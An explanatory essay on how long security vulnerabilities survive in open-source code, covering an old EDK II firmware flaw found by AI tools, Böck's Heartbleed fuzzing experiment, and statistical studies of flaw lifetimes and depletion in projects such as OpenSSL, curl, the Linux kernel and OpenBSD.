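The mistake is in how the driver saves error messages from the network. It copies each message into a 504-byte field. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two errors in the copying loop. When a message is too long, the loop copies the number of bytes by which it exceeds the limit, instead of the number that fit.

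If the field held only 10 bytes, a 14-byte message would make the loop copy 4 bytes, which loses data but doesn't write past the end of the field. A 25-byte message would make it copy 15 bytes and overwrite the 5 bytes after the field. A tester who tried a message only slightly over the limit might therefore see nothing wrong. The second error affects messages that arrive in pieces. After each piece, the loop should move forward by the length of that piece, but it moves by the total length so far, which can take it past the correct position.

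The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the wrong calculation to April 2008. In November 2010, developers carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Early coverage counted the bug's age from the later date, so Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, called it 16 years old.

Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised this code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. In January 2024 Quarkslab, the firm that audited PHP, published nine vulnerabilities, collectively called PixieFail, in the same package of network code. According to SecurityWeek, the firm described its work as a "cursory inspection". Finding nine flaws that way suggests that earlier checks had not been very thorough. Kershaw, citing Ars Technica, adds that the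 fuzzing projects that followed PixieFail also missed the 2008 flaw.

Quarkslab's report follows a normal network boot, in which the machine asks for an address, finds a server and downloads a program. Some of the flaws it found are in how the machine handles the replies to those requests. A successful boot involves no error messages, so a tester who reproduces one step by step may never send any. This may explain why people kept finding problems nearby without finding this one, though none of the fuzzing projects seems to have explained what its harness covered.

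The Hacker News also reports that the package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026 TianoCore, the organisation behind EDK II, ranked it as its highest-priority unmaintained package. The vacancy may help explain why nobody reviewed the rest of the code after PixieFail. It can't explain why the flaw survived the 15 years before that, through several revisions by people responsible for the package.

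AI systems at Google and Anthropic each found the flaw in 2026, and server makers were still distributing the fix in December. Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. According to Faisal, it examined the copying loop and considered what an abnormally large error message would do, a case that human reviewers tend to overlook.

AI searches also have to check some files before others. Carlini and colleagues had their model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. A file that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. This method would probably have rated EDK II's network driver highly, but it might have given a low rating to the bash code behind Shellshock, which only read settings from other programs on the same machine.

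### The Heartbleed test that nobody had run

In April 2015, a year after Heartbleed was disclosed, the security journalist Hanno Böck tested whether an ordinary fuzzer could have caught it. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) describes his test of OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last version with the flaw. He used the fuzzer AFL with AddressSanitizer, a sanitizer included in the two most common free C compilers. Without a sanitizer, the fuzzer would probably have detected nothing. An older tool, Valgrind, could also detect memory errors, but it made programs run about 20 times slower, compared with about 1.8 times for AddressSanitizer.

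AFL could supply inputs only as files, but OpenSSL receives its messages over a network. Böck solved this with a harness that ran two copies of OpenSSL in one program and passed messages between them in memory. The harness saved each message from the handshake, the exchange that opens a TLS connection, as a separate file, and could replace any of these messages with the contents of another file. Böck gave AFL the first handshake message as a sample to alter.

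AFL recorded its first crash about six hours later, when AddressSanitizer stopped the program during an invalid read of 32,768 bytes in the function that handles heartbeats. Böck had not given AFL a heartbeat to start from. According to the error report, OpenSSL was waiting for the client's opening message at the time, so AFL had apparently altered that message until OpenSSL processed it as a heartbeat with a false size.

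Wheeler (2015) had speculated that this combination of tools could have found Heartbleed, and welcomed the confirmation. Kostya Serebryany, who worked on libFuzzer, told Böck that he had reproduced the result with it in even less time.

The experiment doesn't show that OpenSSL's developers could easily have done the same before 2014. Böck tried not to use what he knew about Heartbleed, but he knew there was something to find. AFL existed when the flaw became public, but hardly anyone had heard of it, and Böck had failed to make an earlier version work with AddressSanitizer. He concluded that the AFL of that time probably couldn't have found the bug easily. Readers also told him that Codenomicon had discovered the bug independently by fuzzing, but with a tool built specifically for the protocol. *Fuzzing* (Böck, 2017), a set of workshop slides, uses the phrase "Either not very good or a lot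 of work" for the options before AFL, which were to make blind changes or to write a separate fuzzer for every format.

Michal Zalewski, who created AFL, wondered in a message archived by Openwall why nobody had run the test sooner. He wrote that software vendors always claimed to have no time for open-source projects, but he found this unconvincing because they would have loved the credit for such a discovery. He asked whether setting up AFL for the task had been "too counterintuitive". Arnold (2015), replying on the same mailing list, called saving messages as files clever but doubted that it would extend much beyond the handshakes of a few protocols, and said even those would take some effort.

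Fuzzing took only six hours, but first someone had to write a harness that got the fuzzer to the right code. Böck used the same harness on the latest version of OpenSSL and found nothing. He noted that he could still vary the protocol versions and extensions, so the result applied only to the small part of OpenSSL's behaviour that he had tested.

### Flaws that set off no alarm

A sanitizer would not have detected Shellshock or Log4Shell, and it would also miss errors in arithmetic. OpenSSL's encryption depends on arithmetic with very large numbers, and its function for squaring them, BN_sqr, gave the wrong answer for certain inputs. The program carried on normally because the wrong answer was still a number. The Fuzzing Project, which Böck runs, describes two ways to detect such errors. One is to calculate a number's square with the squaring function and again by ordinary multiplication,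 then compare the results. If BN_sqr returned 145 for 12 and multiplication returned 144, the harness would deliberately crash the program, and the fuzzer would save the input. The other is to run the same calculation in two separate libraries. Comparing OpenSSL with libgcrypt exposed an error in OpenSSL's BN_mod_exp function.

Both methods require a second way of getting the right answer, which is unusually easy to find for arithmetic. To catch Log4Shell, a harness would have needed a rule that text in a log message must never cause a network connection, and anyone who thought of that rule would already have found most of the flaw.

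AI searches for bugs have so far tended to target errors that are easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety bugs partly because they could use AddressSanitizer to tell real bugs from a model's mistakes. All 112 reports they sent about the Firefox browser from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, proved to be real. They had no comparable tool for checking whether a program gives the wrong person permission to do something, so the number of memory errors they found is a poor basis for estimating how many permission flaws remain in the same code.

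## How long do vulnerabilities usually stay in open-source code?

Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for 2.1 years, well under the 7.1-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for vulnerabilities in that library. Their study covered thousands of CVEs, and the hard part was finding out when each flaw had entered the code.

### Dating a flaw from version history

Fixes are fairly easy to date, because developers often put a CVE or bug number in the commit message. But nobody labels the commit that introduces a vulnerability, so researchers work backwards from the fix with `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. If the fix rewrites a faulty line, the flaw may date from the last time someone changed that line. But that change may have been trivial, such as renaming a variable, and when a fix rewrites several lines, they were often last changed in different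 commits.

Suppose a fix rewrites four lines. One commit last changed three of them at the start of 2012, and another changed the fourth at the start of 2016. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) would date the vulnerability to the most recent commit, in 2016. VCCFinder, a research tool for flagging risky commits, would pick the 2012 commit because it accounts for the most lines. Alexopoulos and colleagues would average the dates, weighting each commit by its number of lines, which gives roughly the start of 2013.

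| Method | Date used | Estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | Most recent | 2016 |
| VCCFinder | Most frequent | 2012 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Weighted average | 2013 |

If *d* is the date of a commit and *b* is the number of times the lines lead to it, the weighted average is:

```
(b1 × d1 + b2 × d2 + ...) / (b1 + b2 + ...)
(3 × 2012 + 1 × 2016) / 4 = 2013
```

Li and Paxson chose the latest date so that their figures would be a lower bound on a flaw's age. Sometimes the bound is far too low. For 6.5 percent of their CVEs it was less than ten days, and they found that someone had recently edited the same code for another reason. They also had to leave out the 22.8 percent of commits that only added lines, because a new line has no earlier history. The missing length check in the C example would need that kind of fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues handle such commits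 by tracing the existing lines just before and after an addition. They ignore changes to comments, blank lines and tests.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,171 CVEs whose introducing commits others had already identified by hand. Most were Linux kernel flaws that Ubuntu's security team had traced, and the rest came from Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, and the Apache web server. VCCFinder's developers had reported that their method was 96 percent accurate, but here it picked the right commit only about 40 percent of the time. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated this by 347 days, and the weighted average overestimated it by 117 days.

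Individual estimates were much less accurate. Their errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, or about two and a half years, so the method is of little use for dating any one flaw. Averages are more reliable because estimates that are too early and too late mostly cancel out. The researchers calculate that the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 395 days for a group of 20 CVEs and 176 days for a group of 100. Those margins assume that the method has no consistent bias. It is somewhat biased for the kernel, where it overestimated lifetimes by 163 days on average, and adding more CVEs wouldn't correct that.

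Dates traced by hand can be wrong too. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, searches its history for the commit that introduced each confirmed vulnerability. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, Stenberg (2024) announced that one flaw had lasted 9,039 days, a record for the project. A month later he added a correction, because further testing of old versions had shown that the flaw was introduced much later than he had thought and was not the record. Curl had 161 published vulnerabilities at the time, so even a 20-year error in one of them would have changed the average lifetime by only about 45 days.

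### Eleven projects compared

Alexopoulos and colleagues chose 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVEs. They matched 5,914 of the 11,959 CVEs recorded for these projects to a fix, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of those. They used the hand-checked dates where available and the weighted average for the rest.

| Project | CVEs matched to a fix | Mean lifetime (days) | Median (days) | Mean (years) |
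|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 1,580 | 758 | 585 | 2.1 |
| FFmpeg | 277 | 1,092 | 846 | 3.0 |
| Firefox | 1,498 | 1,339 | 1,082 | 3.7 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 1,733 | 1,364 | 4.7 |
| QEMU | 213 | 1,744 | 1,554 | 4.8 |
| Wireshark | 314 | 1,834 | 1,475 | 5.0 |
| Apache web server | 132 | 1,900 | 1,576 | 5.2 |
| PostgreSQL | 76 | 2,337 | 2,140 | 6.4 |
| OpenSSL | 144 | 2,602 | 2,509 | 7.1 |
| PHP | 281 | 2,872 | 2,676 | 7.9 |
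| tcpdump | 115 | 3,169 | 3,236 | 8.7 |
| All CVEs | 5,914 | 1,501 | 1,078 | 4.1 |

The overall mean of 4.1 years mostly reflects Chromium, Firefox and the Linux kernel, which supplied 77 percent of the matched CVEs. If every project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

Vulnerabilities in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, lasted about four times as long as those in Chromium. A vulnerability can't be older than the code it is in, and developers replace code much faster in some projects than in others, so this gap isn't a reliable measure of how well each project reviews its code. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared vulnerability lifetimes with code age in four projects and found that the average lifetime closely followed the average age of the code. They therefore advise against ranking projects by vulnerability lifetime alone.

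Li and Paxson studied 3,094 CVEs across a much wider range of software, 682 projects, most of which had only one CVE in the data. In half of the projects, the median lifetime was above 438 days. About a third of the CVEs lasted more than three years, compared with about half of those in the 11 projects. The two results are compatible because Li and Paxson's figures are minimums. They also cite earlier work in which people dated kernel flaws by hand and found an average lifetime of about five years, close to the 4.7 in the table.

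### The share that last five or ten years

Short lifetimes are the most common, and the numbers tail off steadily as lifetimes get longer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve describes this well. With a mean of 1,501 days, the share of flaws that last longer than *t* days is:

```
share = e^(-t / 1501)
```

Five years is 1,826 days, which gives e^(−1.22), or about 30 percent.

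| Lifetime | Share of flaws that last longer |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% |
| 3 years | 48% |
| 5 years | 30% |
| 10 years | 9% |

These shares cover only flaws that people eventually found and fixed. The curve fits the data closely over this range. For example, it implies that 9.6 percent of flaws last longer than 3,520 days, and the actual figure was 10 percent. It also implies that about one flaw in ten would last at least as long as Baron Samedit, which went unreported for nine and a half years.

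Taken at face value, the exponential curve means that people find about 22 percent of the remaining flaws each year, whether those flaws are one year old or ten. If people tended to find the easy flaws first, that rate would fall as the flaws aged. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that the flaws within a project are discovered in random order.

The figures for individual projects give some reason to doubt this. The median of an exponential distribution is 69 percent of its mean. For all CVEs together it was 72 percent, but no single project was that close. Chromium's was 77 percent, OpenSSL's was 96 percent, and tcpdump's median was higher than its mean, which can't happen in an exponential distribution. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the fit for single projects satisfactory, but combining projects with very different averages can produce a smooth curve that none of them follows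 closely. The good overall fit is therefore weaker evidence about any one project than it appears.

The curve also fails for the oldest flaws. It fits very well up to about 4,200 days and reasonably well up to 5,000 days (13.7 years), which covers 98 percent of the data. It predicts that 3.6 percent of flaws last longer than that, but only about 2 percent did. An exponential curve never reaches zero, whereas real lifetimes can't exceed the age of the project, so the curve can't be used to judge how unusual Shellshock's 25 years were.

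### Types of flaw

Some kinds of vulnerability last longer than others. In Li and Paxson's data, the median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker's text ends up as part of a database command, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of its memory. They suggested that injection flaws may be found sooner because thousands of people may visit a website and stumble on a problem, and because the code responsible is often small and easy to reason about. Severity made almost no difference to how long a flaw lasted.

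Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that mean lifetimes differed when they sorted all their CVEs into six broad categories, ranging from 1,346 to 1,761 days. But the differences between categories were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Coding errors such as infinite loops and division by zero had the longest mean lifetime overall but the shortest in Firefox, at 715 days. The overall differences arose because some projects have more of certain types of flaw and also have older flaws in general, a case of Simpson's paradox.

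This doesn't fully refute the earlier result. Li and Paxson's findings stayed the same after they adjusted for the uneven number of CVEs per project. None of the 11 projects in the later study is a web application, where SQL injection mostly occurs, so SQL injection flaws may well have shorter lifetimes than memory errors in C programs. Within a large C or C++ project, there is good evidence against a difference in lifetime between types of flaw, although the Firefox result was fairly close to statistical significance.

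### Rising ages

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerabilities have been getting older by the time developers fix them, with the mean age across all 11 projects rising by about 43 days each year. The increase was clear in Chromium, the Linux kernel and the Apache web server, and less certain in four other projects. Firefox, Wireshark, tcpdump and FFmpeg had no particular trend. The kernel's figures did not change noticeably after modern fuzzing became common around 2016.

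The researchers thought the average was probably rising because the code was getting older, while people were still adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them. The average could also rise for a good reason, if developers were adding few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. But young flaws would then have become scarce, which should have changed the shape of the distribution. Instead, it stayed exponential and stretched towards longer lifetimes.

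Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of Chromium's code was rising faster than the average lifetime of its vulnerabilities. This may be a hopeful sign that the oldest code had few flaws left to find, or it may mean that nobody was looking there. The researchers doubted the second explanation because they didn't expect people to search old code very differently from even older code, but the bash feature behind Shellshock is a counterexample.

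The average age of the hand-checked kernel flaws rose by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020, but part of that rise may come from the limits of the kernel's records. Its Git history begins only in 2005, and the researchers excluded flaws that were already present by then. The oldest possible flaw in the set was therefore about six years old in 2011 and about 15 in 2020, so the average would probably have risen even if the kernel and its reviewers had not changed.

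### From publication to repair

Some studies use "lifetime" for a much shorter period. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023) measured from when a CVE was published or first appeared in any project's commit messages, whichever came first, to a project's last commit that mentioned it. They kept only cases that took less than a year. The median was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20 percent chance of remaining unresolved after 150 days.

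Researchers have estimated how long vulnerabilities go unfixed using survival analysis, a set of methods developed in medicine to estimate how long patients live. The calculation takes the share of remaining flaws that stay unfixed through each interval and multiplies these shares together. If developers fix 20 of 100 flaws in the first week and 8 of the remaining 80 in the second, the share still unfixed is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. The method can include known flaws even before anyone has fixed them, but it leaves out undiscovered ones because they aren't in the data.

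The 34 days are in addition to the years before anyone reports a flaw, so they don't conflict with the other studies. They suggest that the wait for a repair is usually a small part of a flaw's lifetime. Projects written mainly in languages that manage memory automatically had a median of 27 days, compared with 56 for those written in languages such as C. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reports that newer versions of the kernel receive fixes sooner and that a flaw's severity is almost unrelated to the delay.

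### New measurements from the kernel and curl

Linux developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a repair to identify the commit that caused the problem, so researchers can date the bug's introduction without `git blame`. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years among 125,183 bugs with these tags. Bugs lasted much longer in some parts of the kernel, averaging 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles.

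That mean is less than half the 4.7 years for kernel vulnerabilities, but according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, only 158 of Qu's bugs had a CVE number. Most were ordinary mistakes, and users probably notice many of those because something stops working. Even so, 13.5 percent of Qu's bugs took more than five years to find, whereas an exponential distribution with the same mean would give about 9 percent. The oldest bug had lasted 20.7 years, almost exactly as long as the kernel's Git history, so it may have been older.

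Qu also concluded that people were finding a much larger share of bugs within a year than they used to. That comparison could overstate the improvement if it groups bugs by the year they were introduced. Any bug from 2024 that was in the data by January 2026 must have been found quickly, and bugs from that year that take longer to find will be added later.

Qu's data ended before most of the AI-assisted bug searches of 2026. TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release had since risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. The increase could raise or lower the average age, depending on whether the searches mostly find old flaws or recent ones.

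Curl has the most detailed record of any single project. Its *Dashboard* measures a vulnerability's age from its introduction to the day someone reported it. Stenberg (2021), in *fixed vulnerabilities were once created*, gave an average of more than 2,700 days, or over seven years. By 2025, the average was about eight years for the 167 flaws then known (Stenberg, 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities*). The median had recently fallen from about seven years to six, but Stenberg thought it was too early to call this a trend. Twelve of the flaws had been in the code for more than 20 years.

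In 2026 Stenberg, posting as bagder, announced another curl flaw, which had lasted a record 24.97 years. A release in late April fixed eight vulnerabilities, four of them between 20.7 and 22.8 years old, according to his post archived by the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL (2026). That share is much higher than the earlier 12 in 167, but the comparison exaggerates the change because curl dates from 1998 and couldn't have had a 20-year-old flaw for most of its history.

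The record was broken again in June. curl's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026) describes a flaw in every version from 7.7, released in March 2001, to 8.20.0. curl keeps network connections open and reuses them to save time. Before reusing one, it should check that the program's settings still match, but the check left out some settings for the certificate and private key that identify the user. A program that changed its key could therefore reuse a connection made with the old one. The project rated the flaw low severity and noted that it was similar to one from 2022. A researcher at the security company Aisle reported it, and SecurityWeek (2026) says the company found it with an AI platform.

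It isn't clear how many of the other old flaws were found by AI tools. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, wrote that almost every security report to curl now involved AI to some degree, though reporters rarely said which tool they had used. The AI discoveries in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and EDK II were all at least 16 years old, but they became well known partly because of their age. They show that AI systems can find very old flaws, but they are weak evidence of how old a typical one is.

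Stenberg proposed using the ages of vulnerabilities to judge whether a project is running out of bugs. If tools could find nearly every bug, the old ones would soon be gone, and new reports would concern only recent ones. As of April 2026, neither the average nor the median age of curl's vulnerabilities had begun to fall. He cautioned that one project was a weak basis for statistics.

The all-time average would also be slow to show a change. Curl had fixed 188 vulnerabilities by the end of April and 215 by September, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for October 14. If the average was still about eight years in April, it would have dropped only to about 6.3 years even if all 49 later flaws had been brand new. The average age of each year's new reports would show a change much sooner.

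## Can the ages of found bugs tell us how many remain?

Stenberg wanted to use the ages of curl's flaws to judge whether the project was running out of them. A one-line calculation can also turn the ages into a rough count of the flaws that people would eventually have found anyway. It sets no upper limit on the number of other flaws.

### Flaws added per year times years in the code

Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities to a project every year, and each one stays in the code for exactly 4.1 years, the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found across 11 projects. At any moment, the code contains only the 410 vulnerabilities added in the last 4.1 years.

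```
number present = number added per year × mean lifetime
410 = 100 × 4.1
```

The lifetimes don't have to be equal. If half the flaws lasted one year and the other half 7.2 years, the number present would still be 50 × 1 + 50 × 7.2 = 410.

Nobody can directly count the flaws that developers add, so the calculation has to use the number they fix. That works only if flaws have long entered and left the code at the same constant rate. Real projects rarely meet this condition. For example, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes were rising.

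Growth can make the formula's estimate much too low. Google (2024) simulated a project similar to its own, assuming that the code doubled in size every six years. Suppose the number of new flaws doubles at the same pace, and every remaining flaw has the same chance of discovery each year. A project that fixes 100 flaws a year at a mean age of 4.1 years then contains about 780 of them, and its developers are adding about 190 a year. The mean age is low only because so many of the flaws are recent. If the number of new flaws fell each year instead, the formula's estimate would be too high.

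Even in a perfect steady state, the 410 would not include flaws that no past method would ever have found. The 4.1 years is an average over only the flaws that someone found, and the 100 a year counts only flaws that someone fixed.

### Flaws that barely affect the averages

Suppose the same project also contains 1,000 harder flaws, each with a 0.1 percent chance of discovery in any given year. About one of them is found each year, so the project now reports 101 flaws a year instead of 100. If the extra flaw is 20 years old, the mean age for that year rises from 4.1 to about 4.3 years. The formula then gives 430 flaws, but the code contains 1,410.

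Nor does one extra find a year reveal how many hard flaws there are, because very different numbers would produce it:

| Hard flaws in the code | Chance of finding each one in a year | Expected finds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Finds would take a very long time to become noticeably rarer. Even with only 100 hard flaws, the expected rate would fall from 1 a year to about 0.8 over two decades, a drop too small to detect from 20 finds.

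Samples of found flaws are biased even when every flaw is equally easy to find. If developers have added 100 flaws a year to a project since it began ten years ago, and people find the remaining flaws at a rate of 5 percent a year, a flaw would last 20 years on average. But no flaw found so far could be more than ten years old, and most of the flaws would be much younger. People would have found about 210 of the 1,000 flaws, at a mean age of about three years. With that mean age and 39 finds in the latest year, the formula would give about 120 remaining flaws, when there would be about 790.

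This bias shrinks as a project gets older, provided that people find most of its flaws within a few decades. It remains for flaws with a 0.1 percent chance of discovery each year, which would take 1,000 years to find on average.

### Rescorla's search for a decline

If searching reduces the number of flaws left, finds should become rarer over time, and the speed of the decline might show how many remain. Rescorla looked for such a decline in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it even if they had not found it themselves, so Rescorla thought publishing flaws was worthwhile only if it left noticeably fewer for attackers to find.

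He used a standard model of software reliability, which treats every flaw as equally likely to be the next one found:

```
finds per year = N × b × e^(-b × t)
```

*N* is the number of flaws in the program at release, *b* is the rate at which people find each one, and *t* is the program's age in years. With 100 flaws and a rate of 0.2, the model predicts about 20 finds a year at first and about 7 a year after five years. A researcher can estimate *N* from the measured decline. If finds do not decline, the model gives no finite estimate.

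Rescorla took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database and measured each one's age from the release of the earliest affected version. He then separately examined Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He fitted trend lines to the number of flaws found each quarter and saw no statistically significant decline in any of the four programs. He also grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

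That is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The trend was downward in three of the four programs, but there were too few flaws to be sure. For FreeBSD, the best-fitting curve implied an average flaw lifetime of three years, with a standard error almost as large.

When Rescorla pooled all the flaws and ignored the known biases, a declining curve did fit. Taken literally, it implied that over 30 programs, including Windows, Internet Explorer and the Linux kernel, had 1,521 flaws in total, only 130 more than people had already found. Rescorla treated this fit as the most favourable case for depletion (a fall in the supply of flaws), not as an estimate of how many remained.

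He thought a mixture was more likely, in which some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks. He mentioned several flaws in OpenSSH, a remote login program, that dated from the original SSH code and had survived the OpenSSH team's audits. His mixture resembles the project with 1,000 hard flaws, and his data could not have shown how large the remainder was.

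### Falling reports in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used better data and reported a decline. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security and every change to its code was public. They went through the source code by hand to find when each flaw had first appeared, rather than relying on the versions listed in a database.

The study started with version 2.3, released on May 19, 1998, and followed the project until November 2005. It focused mainly on "foundational" flaws, those already in the code when that version came out. Developers could not add to this group afterwards, so new code could not hide a decline.

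Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD during the study, 87 were foundational. Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. Ozment and Schechter fitted a reliability model in which the expected rate fell from about 19 reports a year at the start to 9 at the end. They used it to estimate that 67.6 percent of the foundational vulnerabilities had been found, which implies about 129 in all and about 42 still to find.

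The evidence for the decline is more convincing than the evidence for the estimate of 42. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably well. They also counted some bundles of fixes as a single flaw, which they acknowledged could make depletion look faster than it was.

A more basic objection applies to any study of this kind, because the number of finds depends on how hard people look:

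```
finds = flaws left × effort × chance of finding each flaw per unit of effort
```

If half as many people search for bugs, they find half as many, even though the number remaining is almost unchanged. Ozment and Schechter raised this problem themselves, noting that reports don't record how many people examined the software, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain. A growing number of searchers could also keep the number of bugs found constant while the number remaining shrank. Estimates based on the overlap between separate searches avoid some of this difficulty but need assumptions of their own.

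People may well have put less effort over time into looking for flaws in OpenBSD's older code, even though that code was still in use. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter thought that new security features, such as OpenSSH, probably attracted more than their share of attention from people hunting for flaws.

### The 1998 flaw and the 2006 estimate

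The flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD's selective acknowledgement (SACK) code dates from 1998 and was present for most of that study's period, but it doesn't count against the estimate of 67.6 percent because it wasn't a foundational flaw. Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw from the first release that contained it. By that rule, this one began with version 2.5, since OpenBSD's list of changes between versions 2.4 and 2.5 includes SACK support, turned on by default.

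The SACK flaw does matter for what Ozment and Schechter reported about version 2.5. By the end of their study, people had found six flaws that began with that version. The five found within six years of its release had a median lifetime of 445 days, the shortest of the four versions compared. To compare them, the researchers had to assume that people had found every flaw within six years, which they called a "gross simplifying assumption". OpenBSD (2026) patched the SACK flaw on March 25, 2026, more than 20 years after the study ended.

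Another flaw from the same period became known in 2026. Argus' *A 27-Year-Old Authentication Bypass in OpenBSD's PPP Stack* describes a mistake in the password check for PPP links, which some broadband connections use. The check had been faulty since developers added it in July 1999, so this flaw is also newer than the foundational code.

These two discoveries are compatible with the decline in reports, since Ozment and Schechter estimated with their model that about a third of even the foundational flaws were still undiscovered. But the version with the shortest median lifetime also contained one of the longest-lived flaws known in OpenBSD, and nothing in the ages of the other six flaws would have suggested it.

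### Later studies of OpenBSD, Firefox and Apache

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the OpenBSD study to cover 1998 to 2020. It recorded 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of which were found after the earlier study. Discoveries fell from about 20 a year during the earlier study to about 8 a year afterwards. The paper also recorded 1,630 flaws in Firefox from 2011 to 2020.

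They estimated the number of undiscovered flaws per million lines of code in each project at various dates. The number generally fell over time in both projects, and they concluded that both had become more secure. Newly written code didn't show the same steady improvement.

Much of that fall would have appeared even if nothing had improved. Shi and colleagues could count a flaw as undiscovered at a past date only if someone found it later. They had 20 years of later finds for a date in 2000, but only one year for a date in 2019 and none for the last day of the study, when the count would have been zero. They acknowledged that the true figures for recent releases could be higher. The SACK flaw was in OpenBSD for almost the whole 22 years and is missing from every count. The drop from 20 reports a year to 8 doesn't depend on later finds, but it could reflect less searching.

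The amount of attention each project receives also complicates Shi and colleagues' comparison of Firefox and OpenBSD. Firefox averaged 45.94 undiscovered flaws per million lines and OpenBSD 3.86, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Shi and colleagues pointed out that Firefox has more users, so more attackers and researchers may want to examine it. If few people look for flaws in a project, a count like this will be low however many its code contains.

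In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) looked for diminishing returns in security fixes. If the easy flaws were running out, each fix should take more work and developers should make fewer fixes. They matched security reports to the commits that fixed them, using 292 reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache server. They then tracked the average number of these commits over each 365-day period.

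Mozilla's rate of vulnerability fixes fell by 93 percent from its peak in 2007, but this doesn't show that flaws were running out, because developers were moving to a new repository and commits of every kind had nearly stopped in the old one. Apache's rate had been roughly constant since 2007, and Tomcat's had risen. Neuhaus and Plattner found no evidence that the supply of easily fixed flaws was running out.

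Their result is compatible with the decline in OpenBSD because they counted all fixes, including those for recently added flaws. The number of fixes can hold steady as old flaws run out if developers keep adding new ones. The data were also thin. Tomcat's security reports identified the relevant commits only from 2008 onwards, so they had to exclude 68 of its 89 CVEs, including all the earlier ones. Those exclusions could account for part of the rise.

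### Old flaws in new releases

A new version of a program may lead people to examine old code again. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined the first exploitable flaw disclosed after each of 700 releases of 38 widely used programs. In 77 percent of cases, the flaw also affected at least one earlier version. For open-source programs, the share was 83 percent.

Clark and colleagues argued that these flaws could not have been easy to find, since people had already had a chance to spot them in earlier versions. That may be true of many, but the 77 percent is less surprising than it sounds. Most of the code in a new release is usually old, so most of its flaws should be old too. In Ozment and Schechter's data, foundational code made up at least 61 percent of the final version, and 62 percent of reported flaws were foundational. Clark and colleagues also included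 minor releases, some of which may have changed little.

Clark and colleagues found that in 62 percent of releases, the first flaw took longer to find than the next one did after it. If flaws were found at a constant rate, this would happen about half the time. They call this early quiet period a "honeymoon", and its median length was 110 days. A release has all its flaws on the first day, so a shortage of flaws can't explain the slow start. They suggest that people need time to learn the software, or that the first discovery attracts others to the same area.

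In any program, a low rate of discovery may therefore mean either that few flaws are left or that nobody has yet learned the code well enough to find more, as with Bash before Shellshock.

### Older code in Android

Google's experience with Android provides some of the best evidence that old code contains fewer flaws of the kind that people find. Google calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. These aren't direct counts. Google assumed that flaws disappear at a constant rate, and it used the lifetimes of known flaws to work out how many would be left after five years:

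```
e^(5 / 4.1) = 3.4
e^(5 / 2.5) = 7.4
```

The lower figure uses the 4.1 years from Alexopoulos and colleagues. The higher one uses the shorter lifetimes Google observed in Android and Chromium, which correspond to an average of about 2.5 years.

Both figures are therefore biased, because they come from samples that include only found bugs. Suppose new code contains 100 ordinary flaws and 50 that people will almost never find. After five years, about 30 of the ordinary flaws and all 50 of the others would remain. The total would have fallen from 150 to about 80, a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.4.

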